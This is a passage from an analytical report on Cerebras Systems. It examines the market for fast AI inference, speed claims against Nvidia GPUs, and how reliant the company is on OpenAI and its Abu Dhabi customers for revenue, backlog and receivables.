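A customer in a hurry therefore pays four times as much as one who can wait. Anthropic, which develops a competing model, also charged double for 2.5 times the speed on Claude Opus 4.8, according to *What is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a blog post from the software company Appwrite.

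Paying double is reasonable for anyone who is actually waiting for the output. OpenAI's promotional rate for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was $40 per million output tokens in Fast mode, twice the Standard rate. The 100,000 tokens in the earlier example would cost $2 at Standard speed and $4 in Fast mode. If Fast mode raised the speed from 100 to 250 tokens per second, the extra $2 would save ten minutes, or $12 per hour saved. Agents also read a lot of input, which customers pay for. Even if that tripled the bill, the saved time would cost $36 an hour, which is less than most programmers cost their employers.

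SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*, which the chip research firm published just before the stock listing, treats these tiers as proof that buyers prefer fast tokens and calls this preference the key reason for OpenAI's spending on Cerebras. Buyers probably do prefer speed, but a price list doesn't show how many customers choose each mode. The market for speed would be real but small if 5% of tokens went through Fast mode, while a 50% share would give Cerebras a much stronger case.

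There is even less evidence from Cerebras's own machines. OpenAI offered Codex-Spark as a research preview to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, with a separate usage limit, so subscribers paid nothing extra for the speed. OpenAI warned of queues when demand was high. That could mean that many people wanted to use the model or that OpenAI had few machines, which was certainly true in February 2026, a month after the first deliveries.

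Codex-Spark also made users choose between speed and ability, because it was a small model. OpenAI removed much of that tradeoff in August, when it began running GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, on Cerebras machines. OpenAI said the service, called Ultrafast, wrote up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times the Standard speed. The trading firm Jane Street was among the first users, and one of its developers said the speed made it practical to work "in a more focused and productive way". The launch shows that businesses like the speed, but not how much they would pay for it, because OpenAI limited the preview to selected customers and published no price at first.

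### Who measured "up to 15 times faster"

In the amendment, Cerebras claims to be "up to 15 times faster" but doesn't name a model or GPU system alongside the claim. Elsewhere in the document, it says Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, found its service to be the fastest on the market.

Cerebras's speed lead over GPUs has varied a lot across several tests by Artificial Analysis. The table gives tokens per second per user. The GPU speeds for 2024 and 2026 are calculated from the reported multiples.

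| Date | Model | Cerebras | Fastest GPU result | Cerebras's lead |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October 2024 | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 2,100 | 131 | 16 times |
| May 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 2,500 | 1,000 | 2.5 times |
| May 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 981 | 146 | 6.7 times |

The 2024 result comes from a press release in which Cerebras also claimed to be 68 times faster than the large general-purpose clouds. The 2026 result comes from VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, so it is a much better test of whether wafers can serve large models quickly. Activant Capital, an investment firm, says Artificial Analysis tested the model through an endpoint not open to the public. A busy shared service might be slower.

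The Kimi test can also support very different claims about Cerebras's speed. Cerebras was 6.7 times faster than the next-fastest cloud and 23 times faster than the median one, which generated about 43 tokens per second. A claim of "15 times" lies between the two. Cerebras's website now advertises "up to 30x", and in July Feldman gave a range of 10 to 30. These numbers may all be accurate for some model and some competitor, but the 6.7 figure is the most relevant to a buyer choosing between the best available services.

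Even that number partly reflects what GPU clouds choose to sell. A company selling an open model such as Kimi competes mostly on price, so it has good reason to batch many users and give each a slow, cheap stream of tokens.

### OpenAI's fast service on Nvidia chips

In October 2026, OpenAI released an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra, a newer and more expensive model than GPT-5.6 Sol, and ran it on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Ultrafast is up to eight times as fast as Astra's Standard mode, according to Nvidia's own account, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), which doesn't give the speed in tokens per second.

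Two months after introducing Ultrafast as a service powered by Cerebras, OpenAI was selling a newer model under the same name on chips from Cerebras's main competitor. The launch is partly good for Cerebras, because OpenAI probably would not have built a second very fast service if customers had shown no interest in the first. But it weakens the claim that only special hardware can provide the speed.

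Cerebras's shortage of finished data centers may explain this, since the company couldn't have supplied much more capacity that autumn. Astra may also be so large that it would need an impractical number of wafers. Either way, this is still a concern for Cerebras, because a customer that learns to get eight times the speed from GPUs during a shortage will still know how to do it when the shortage ends.

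Three rough comparisons suggest how far ahead Cerebras is of GPUs that someone has tuned for speed:

- In the 2025 test, on a model for which Nvidia had tuned its software, Cerebras was about 2.5 times faster.
- If the median Kimi service could also become eight times faster, it would reach about 340 tokens per second, and Cerebras's lead would be 2.9 times.
- OpenAI's two Ultrafast modes run at 14 and 8 times Standard speed. If the two models had the same Standard speed, Cerebras's version would be 1.75 times faster.

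None of these is a proper test, and the last compares different models, but together they suggest that Cerebras is two or three times as fast as GPUs, rather than 15 times. If it is three times as fast, the agent in the earlier example would take 367 seconds on Cerebras at 1,500 tokens per second and 500 seconds on GPUs at 500 tokens per second, a saving of just over two minutes.

This limits what Cerebras and its customers can charge. For a programmer whose time costs $100 an hour, cutting the task from 1,300 seconds to 367 is worth about $26. If a GPU service already offers 800 tokens per second, moving to 1,500 saves only 58 seconds, worth about $1.60. Some users will pay that, particularly for tasks with little tool time, but it is a much smaller premium.

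### Which chip makes the cheaper token

The claim that GPUs can't match Cerebras is partly about price, but there is less public evidence on that. Cerebras argues that its design should save money because keeping data on the wafer takes less power than moving it between chips and needs less networking equipment. OpenAI wrote in February that GPUs "deliver the most cost effective tokens for broad usage" and described Cerebras as an addition for work that needs very low latency.

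Both can be right, because the cost of a token on a GPU depends on how fast the user wants it. Suppose a group of GPUs can serve either 64 users at 50 tokens per second each or 8 users at 200. It produces 3,200 tokens per second in the first case but only 1,600 in the second, so each token costs twice as much at the higher speed. The cost keeps rising as the operator serves fewer users at higher speeds, and at some speed Cerebras's wafer becomes cheaper. Cerebras has little to offer customers who don't need that speed, but it may be the only sensible choice for those who need to go faster.

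Better GPU software moves that point upward. According to Harris, OpenAI used its own AI models to improve the programs that run Astra on Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI's head of inference credits Nvidia's tools and documentation with making the models good at this. Cerebras can use AI to improve its software too, but Nvidia's chips have many more users and much more published code, so AI models have more to learn from.

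### Other fast hardware

Nvidia also has a more direct route into Cerebras's market. In December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, a startup whose chips keep a model's weights in on-chip SRAM, as Cerebras's wafer does, and hired Groq's founder. Groq's first chip held only 230 megabytes, so it would take about 600 of them to hold the 70-billion-parameter model that fits on four wafers. Cerebras avoids having to connect that many chips by leaving the wafer whole. But Nvidia is very good at connecting chips, and it can sell a Groq-based product to customers who already use its GPUs.

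Several startups are also trying to get around the limits of GPU memory. Activant Capital names Positron, Majestic, Etched, d-Matrix and MatX, and expects a wave of new designs to reach production within two years. It suggests that a smaller AI developer could follow OpenAI's approach with Cerebras by paying one of these startups early for capacity and construction and designing its models to fit the chip. Most chip startups fail or arrive late, as Cerebras's own first years show, so all five are unlikely to become serious competitors, but one good one would be enough to weaken Cerebras's position.

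Cerebras is also improving its machines, and in November Securities Times (证券时报) reported that the CS-4 was about to enter mass production. To keep a two- or threefold lead over Nvidia, Cerebras has to improve as fast as Nvidia does while spending far less on research.

### Whether the demand will last

Feldman talks as if demand for speed had no limit, but Cerebras formally warns investors that OpenAI could leave without another customer taking its place. Such warnings are standard, but this one describes a real uncertainty because the market has so far always had a shortage.

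In 2026 demand for almost every kind of AI computing exceeded supply. SemiAnalysis wrote that demand was so strong "it's making everyone look good". A company may rent Cerebras's wafer-scale chips only because it can't get enough GPUs, so growth in Cerebras's cloud revenue can't show how many customers would choose it if GPUs were easy to get.

Cerebras argues that customers who adopt fast inference rarely go back to slower services, because their users come to expect the speed and their engineers stop working on other ways to reduce delays. This is plausible, but it makes customers dependent on fast inference, not on Cerebras specifically. A programmer who wants OpenAI's fastest service sets an option called "ultrafast" in the request. OpenAI can decide which hardware handles it, and the programmer has no particular reason to care as long as the tokens arrive quickly.

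Falling prices are another problem for sellers of fast inference. In August, according to Appwrite, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 per million output tokens at Standard speed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists a price of $10 for a later model in the same line, which OpenAI says nearly matches Astra on coding and professional work. If customers will pay double for speed, the premium falls from $30 to $10 per million tokens, and sellers would have to sell three times as many fast tokens to earn the same amount from it.

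OpenAI's take-or-pay contract protects Cerebras from the fall for now. The fall will first affect Cerebras's business with customers who buy by the token, and will affect its business with OpenAI when the two companies negotiate extensions.

Some changes should help Cerebras, though. Cheaper tokens encourage people to give agents longer tasks, and if they write more while tool time stays the same, the chip's speed matters more. Software companies are also likely to make their tools faster now that agents, rather than people, are waiting for them. If tool time in the example fell from 300 seconds to 60, moving from 800 to 1,500 tokens per second would shorten the task by 32% instead of 14%.

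Demand for fast inference will probably last, because people have long paid to wait less and agents give them more to wait for. It is much less certain that customers will need Cerebras to get it. OpenAI's earliest three-year tranches expire in January 2029. By then OpenAI will have run its Ultrafast service on GPUs for more than two years, so it will know what the same speed costs on GPUs before it decides whether to extend.

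## Whether the shift reduced dependence on a few customers

Losing OpenAI would matter less if Cerebras had many other large buyers. When it filed to go public, it had two others, both in Abu Dhabi, which together supplied 86% of its revenue in 2025. Whether the cloud has reduced Cerebras's reliance on a few customers depends on whether one counts past purchases, unpaid bills, or contracts for future purchases.

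### What customers have bought

In its May amendment, Cerebras says G42 accounted for 85.0% of revenue in 2024. In 2025 MBZUAI accounted for 62.0% and G42 for 24.0%.

The report for the first quarter of 2026 lists a "Customer A" with 63% of revenue and a "Customer B" with 11%. Customer A owed 78% of the money customers had yet to pay Cerebras at the end of 2025, which matches MBZUAI's share. Cerebras describes the two customers as related parties, so Customer B is almost certainly G42. The table converts the percentages into millions of dollars.

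| Period | MBZUAI | G42 | OpenAI | All others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | under 29 | 247 | 0 | up to 44 |
| 2025 | 316 | 122 | 0 | 71 |
| Q1 2025 | 24 | 64 | 0 | 12 |
| Q1 2026 | 122 | 21 | 17 | 33 |

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Accountants call two organizations related parties when one can influence the other, or a third party can influence both, so they may not act as independent buyers. G42 and MBZUAI's combined share of Cerebras's sales rose slightly in 2025, from at least 85% to 86%, even though G42's own share fell by 61 points.

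According to Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42*, G42 bought 97% of the hardware Cerebras sold in the first half of 2024. That leaves about $3 million in hardware sales to all other customers over those six months, roughly the reported price of one machine.

The two Abu Dhabi customers' share of revenue fell to 74% in the first quarter of 2026, from 88% a year earlier. Their combined purchases rose by 63%, to $143 million, but sales to other customers grew faster. OpenAI accounted for only 9% of revenue that quarter.

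OpenAI's share then rose quickly. Cerebras credited about $64 million of OpenAI's bills against its loan in the second quarter. Subtracting the $14.5 million of reimbursed data center costs leaves about $50 million, or 24% of core revenue. This estimate is rough because bills and revenue don't always fall in the same quarter.

These figures also depend on who counts as a customer. In its 2024 draft, Cerebras says it counts only parties it invoices directly. A thousand companies using Cerebras through Amazon's cloud would therefore count as one customer, Amazon. Their demand might be varied, but Amazon could still end the arrangement for all of them at once.

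### What customers owe

At the end of 2024, G42 owed 91.0% of Cerebras's receivables (bills that customers haven't yet paid), and a year later MBZUAI owed 77.9%.

The 2025 figure makes the risk look larger than it was, because receivables totaled only $50.4 million. MBZUAI owed about $39 million of that, or some 45 days' worth of its purchases that year. Cerebras also held $354.5 million in customer deposits, seven times what customers owed it. A default by MBZUAI would have hurt Cerebras mainly through lost future orders.

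By March 2026, MBZUAI's share of receivables had fallen to 41%, and G42's was 13%. A customer identified only as Customer C owed 32%, or about $20 million. Customer C accounted for less than 10% of the quarter's revenue, so it owed more than Cerebras had earned from it that quarter, perhaps because Cerebras had billed it in advance.

Receivables can understate Cerebras's dependence on OpenAI, because Cerebras credits what it bills OpenAI against its loan from OpenAI. OpenAI could become the largest customer while owing very little.

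### What customers have promised to buy

Cerebras says only that a "significant amount" of its backlog comes from OpenAI. The founders value the OpenAI contract at more than $20 billion, and $20 billion would be 81% of the $24.6 billion backlog at the end of 2025.

OpenAI's true share of the backlog is probably higher, because the backlog also includes its reimbursements for the first 250 megawatts. If those come to $2 million per megawatt-year, they would add $2 billion over four years. Unless the founders had already counted them, OpenAI's share would be about 90%. It can't have been much above 99%, because Cerebras had $167 million of deferred revenue, which other customers had paid for work it had not yet done.

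Cerebras once relied on G42 for future sales in a similar way. Sacra reports that G42 had committed to buy $1.43 billion of systems and services, about ten times Cerebras's total revenue in the first half of 2024. OpenAI's commitment is about 39 times Cerebras's revenue for all of 2025.

The backlog of signed contracts is therefore at least as concentrated as past revenue, but in a different customer, OpenAI. But it probably understates the Abu Dhabi business, because Cerebras can sign, deliver and record the revenue from a hardware order within a few months, while OpenAI's capacity stays in the backlog for years.

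### The security review and export licenses

G42 also planned to become a shareholder, so its stake was reviewed by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body that checks foreign investments in American companies for national security risks. The website 7wData reports that the committee examined G42's past ties to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and gave clearance in March 2025. The review delayed Cerebras's first attempt to list its shares, but it doesn't explain why Cerebras withdrew the filing in October 2025, six months after the clearance.

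Export licensing depends on where the machines go rather than on who owns shares. From late 2023, American rules required a license to ship the most advanced AI chips to the Emirates. G42 could avoid needing one by keeping the machines it bought in the United States, as it did with the first Condor Galaxy systems, in California.

Cerebras's revenue from customers billed in the United States fell by 34% in 2025, from $282.7 million to $187.6 million. *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (Burke, 2026) treats this as a sign of growing dependence on the Emirates, but most of that revenue came from G42, which is itself Emirati. Cerebras billed only $7.6 million outside the United States in 2024, so it must have billed at least $239 million of G42's purchases inside the country. If Cerebras billed MBZUAI abroad, American revenue from customers other than G42 rose from at most $44 million in 2024 to at least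 $65 million in 2025.

Burke's concern about export controls is still reasonable. Revenue billed abroad rose from 3% of the total in 2024 to 63% in 2025, and nearly all of the increase matches MBZUAI's purchases. A billing address doesn't show where a machine is installed, but if MBZUAI installed its machines in the United Arab Emirates, Cerebras became much more dependent on export licenses in the same year that it was building its American cloud.

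### An American buyer

Cerebras doesn't need an export license to run a machine for OpenAI in Dallas, and OpenAI's warrant doesn't raise concerns about foreign government influence. A dispute between the US and the UAE could stop shipments to MBZUAI without affecting Cerebras's service to OpenAI. In this respect, OpenAI is a safer customer for Cerebras than the old one, even if it is just as dominant.

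The cloud is also expanding beyond North America. On the August earnings call, Feldman listed sites in France, Finland and Norway among those operating or under contract, according to Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*. Exporting to these countries is politically much easier than exporting to the Gulf.

In exchange, Cerebras has taken on more commercial risk. G42 and MBZUAI are backed by a rich state, while OpenAI has to pay from its sales and money from investors. If OpenAI stopped paying, Cerebras would lose that revenue and still have the machines and leases.

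### Customer, lender and prospective shareholder

Like G42 before it, OpenAI is more than a customer of Cerebras. G42 was the main customer, planned to invest, and owned machines on which Cerebras sold computing to others. OpenAI is the main source of future revenue, has lent Cerebras $1.0 billion, and can earn a large block of shares. Burke estimates that OpenAI could own about 10% of Cerebras, below the 13% calculated earlier, probably because Burke also counted shares promised to employees.

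Owning shares in Cerebras would give OpenAI only a weak incentive to bargain less hard over fees. If OpenAI held 13% of the company and persuaded it to cut OpenAI's fees by $1 billion, OpenAI would save that amount and bear only $130 million of the loss to shareholders. Even if the total value of the shares fell by twice the lost fees, OpenAI's stake would lose $260 million, far less than the $1 billion OpenAI saved.

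OpenAI's influence over Cerebras comes from their contract, including OpenAI's termination rights and the limits on Cerebras's sales to OpenAI's named competitors. The warrant won't give OpenAI control, because the shares it covers carry no votes. Cerebras expected holders of Class B shares, which carry 20 votes each, to have about 99.2% of the voting power after the offering.

The loan is less worrying than many between suppliers and customers because the customer lent to the supplier. A supplier that lends to a customer may be paying for its own sales, and it can lose both the loan and the revenue if the customer fails. The warrant is closer to this concern, since Cerebras is giving away shares to win business.

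The loan also protects Cerebras for a while if OpenAI runs short of money, because OpenAI has in effect already paid for the computing that Cerebras will deliver to repay the loan. If OpenAI failed to pay later bills, OpenAI would be in breach, and ending the contract for that reason would not by itself make the loan due immediately. OpenAI's ability to pay in cash therefore matters mainly from the second half of 2027, or later if the buildings are late.

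By then OpenAI's payments will be much larger, rising to at least about $5 billion a year for the full 750 megawatts. In November 2025, a month before the contract, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualized revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of 2025. Those commitments average about $175 billion a year, so the Cerebras contract would be less than 3% of them.

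OpenAI could easily pay for its Cerebras orders if its sales keep growing, but it might not be able to pay for everything it has ordered from all its suppliers. If it had to choose, it would probably keep the computing that earns the most per dollar spent. Cerebras would compare well only if OpenAI's users were still paying a good premium for speed.

### The case for many smaller customers

The cloud lets Cerebras sell to customers who would never buy a machine. To run a 70-billion-parameter model on its own machines, a company would need four of them, at a total cost of up to $12 million. It can test the hosted service for a few dollars and spend more only if its users like it.

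Some evidence suggests the shift is reducing Cerebras's dependence on a few customers. Revenue from customers other than OpenAI and the two Abu Dhabi customers nearly tripled between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, from about $12 million to $33 million. In 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*, these other customers were a mix of businesses, governments and cloud customers, none large enough to change that dependence much.

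The customers that Cerebras named in its second-quarter results come from several industries. Cognition and Lovable, which make AI coding tools, signed new agreements for cloud capacity. The payments company Block, the design software maker Figma, the financial research service AlphaSense and the drugmaker GSK use Cerebras for agents. The security company CrowdStrike uses it to run language models that inspect business traffic in transit, which requires models fast enough not to delay the traffic.

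Security is perhaps the most useful addition, because demand for it doesn't depend on how many people are writing code. Cognition and Lovable share more of OpenAI's risks. All three sell coding agents, so a fall in what programmers will pay for speed would hurt them all. Cognition and Lovable also compete with OpenAI's coding tools, and if either startup lost out to OpenAI, Cerebras would lose that startup's business.

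Feldman also told analysts that Cerebras had signed six deals worth more than $30 million in the quarter, and gave them as an example of growth outside OpenAI and the hyperscalers. If each was worth at least that much, they totaled at least $180 million, which is more than a third of Cerebras's 2025 revenue but only 0.7% of its backlog.

The six deals can't have been enormous. Cerebras's backlog rose from $25.0 billion to $25.4 billion during the quarter, while it recorded $180 million of revenue. New contracts and revisions therefore added roughly $0.6 billion at most, or about $100 million per deal if nothing else contributed. The average could be higher only if Cerebras reduced its estimate for OpenAI or some of the deals were too short to count toward the backlog. Feldman didn't say which customers signed the six deals, and MBZUAI or G42 could be among them.

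OpenAI's order may also slow Cerebras's search for other customers, because all hosted customers need space in the same scarce buildings. With credits and possible cancellations at stake, Cerebras has good reason to give OpenAI the next finished building and make smaller customers wait. Wheatley infers from OpenAI's large share of the backlog that other buyers don't have to wait so long, which may be true for those buying hardware.

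### Whether OpenAI's share will fall

杨 reports that on the August call, Feldman said OpenAI would remain an important customer in 2027, but he expected its share of revenue to shrink over time as business from AWS, coding and security grew. According to Zhitong Finance's summary, Cerebras also expects "new cloud" vendors, smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI computing, to become an important part of its business in 2027.

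OpenAI's share of Cerebras's backlog is almost bound to fall, since at about 90% it has little room to rise. The backlog was $26.1 billion at the end of September. If none of the new contracts since December came from OpenAI, and completed work and credits for late capacity reduced OpenAI's part by about $1 billion, its share would be about 80%.

OpenAI's share of Cerebras's revenue probably has to rise before it can fall. In the schedule used earlier to estimate Cerebras's need for cash, an average of 200 megawatts is in service for OpenAI in 2027 and 625 in 2028. At $6.7 million to $8.9 million per megawatt-year, OpenAI would pay $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion in 2027. Cerebras hopes for about $2.9 billion in core revenue that year, so OpenAI would account for roughly half, about twice its share in the second quarter of 2026.

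In 2028, OpenAI would pay Cerebras $4.2 billion to $5.6 billion. To keep OpenAI's share of revenue at half, Cerebras would have to earn as much from its other customers, three to five times what they would bring in during 2027. Small deals would probably not be enough, since a $30 million contract spread over three years brings in $10 million a year, and Cerebras would need more than 400 of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle could buy on the necessary scale, and Cerebras already lists AWS among the customers whose loss would harm it.

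Tom's Hardware expected the AWS and OpenAI contracts to diversify Cerebras's revenue, and the OpenAI contract did so in 2026. With Abu Dhabi's share falling and OpenAI's still moderate, revenue was probably spread more evenly than at any time since G42's first big order. It is likely to become concentrated again as OpenAI's capacity opens, unless the cloud companies buy much more than they have announced. Construction delays could hold down revenue from OpenAI for a while, so a low OpenAI share in 2027 would be a good sign only if its capacity had opened on time.
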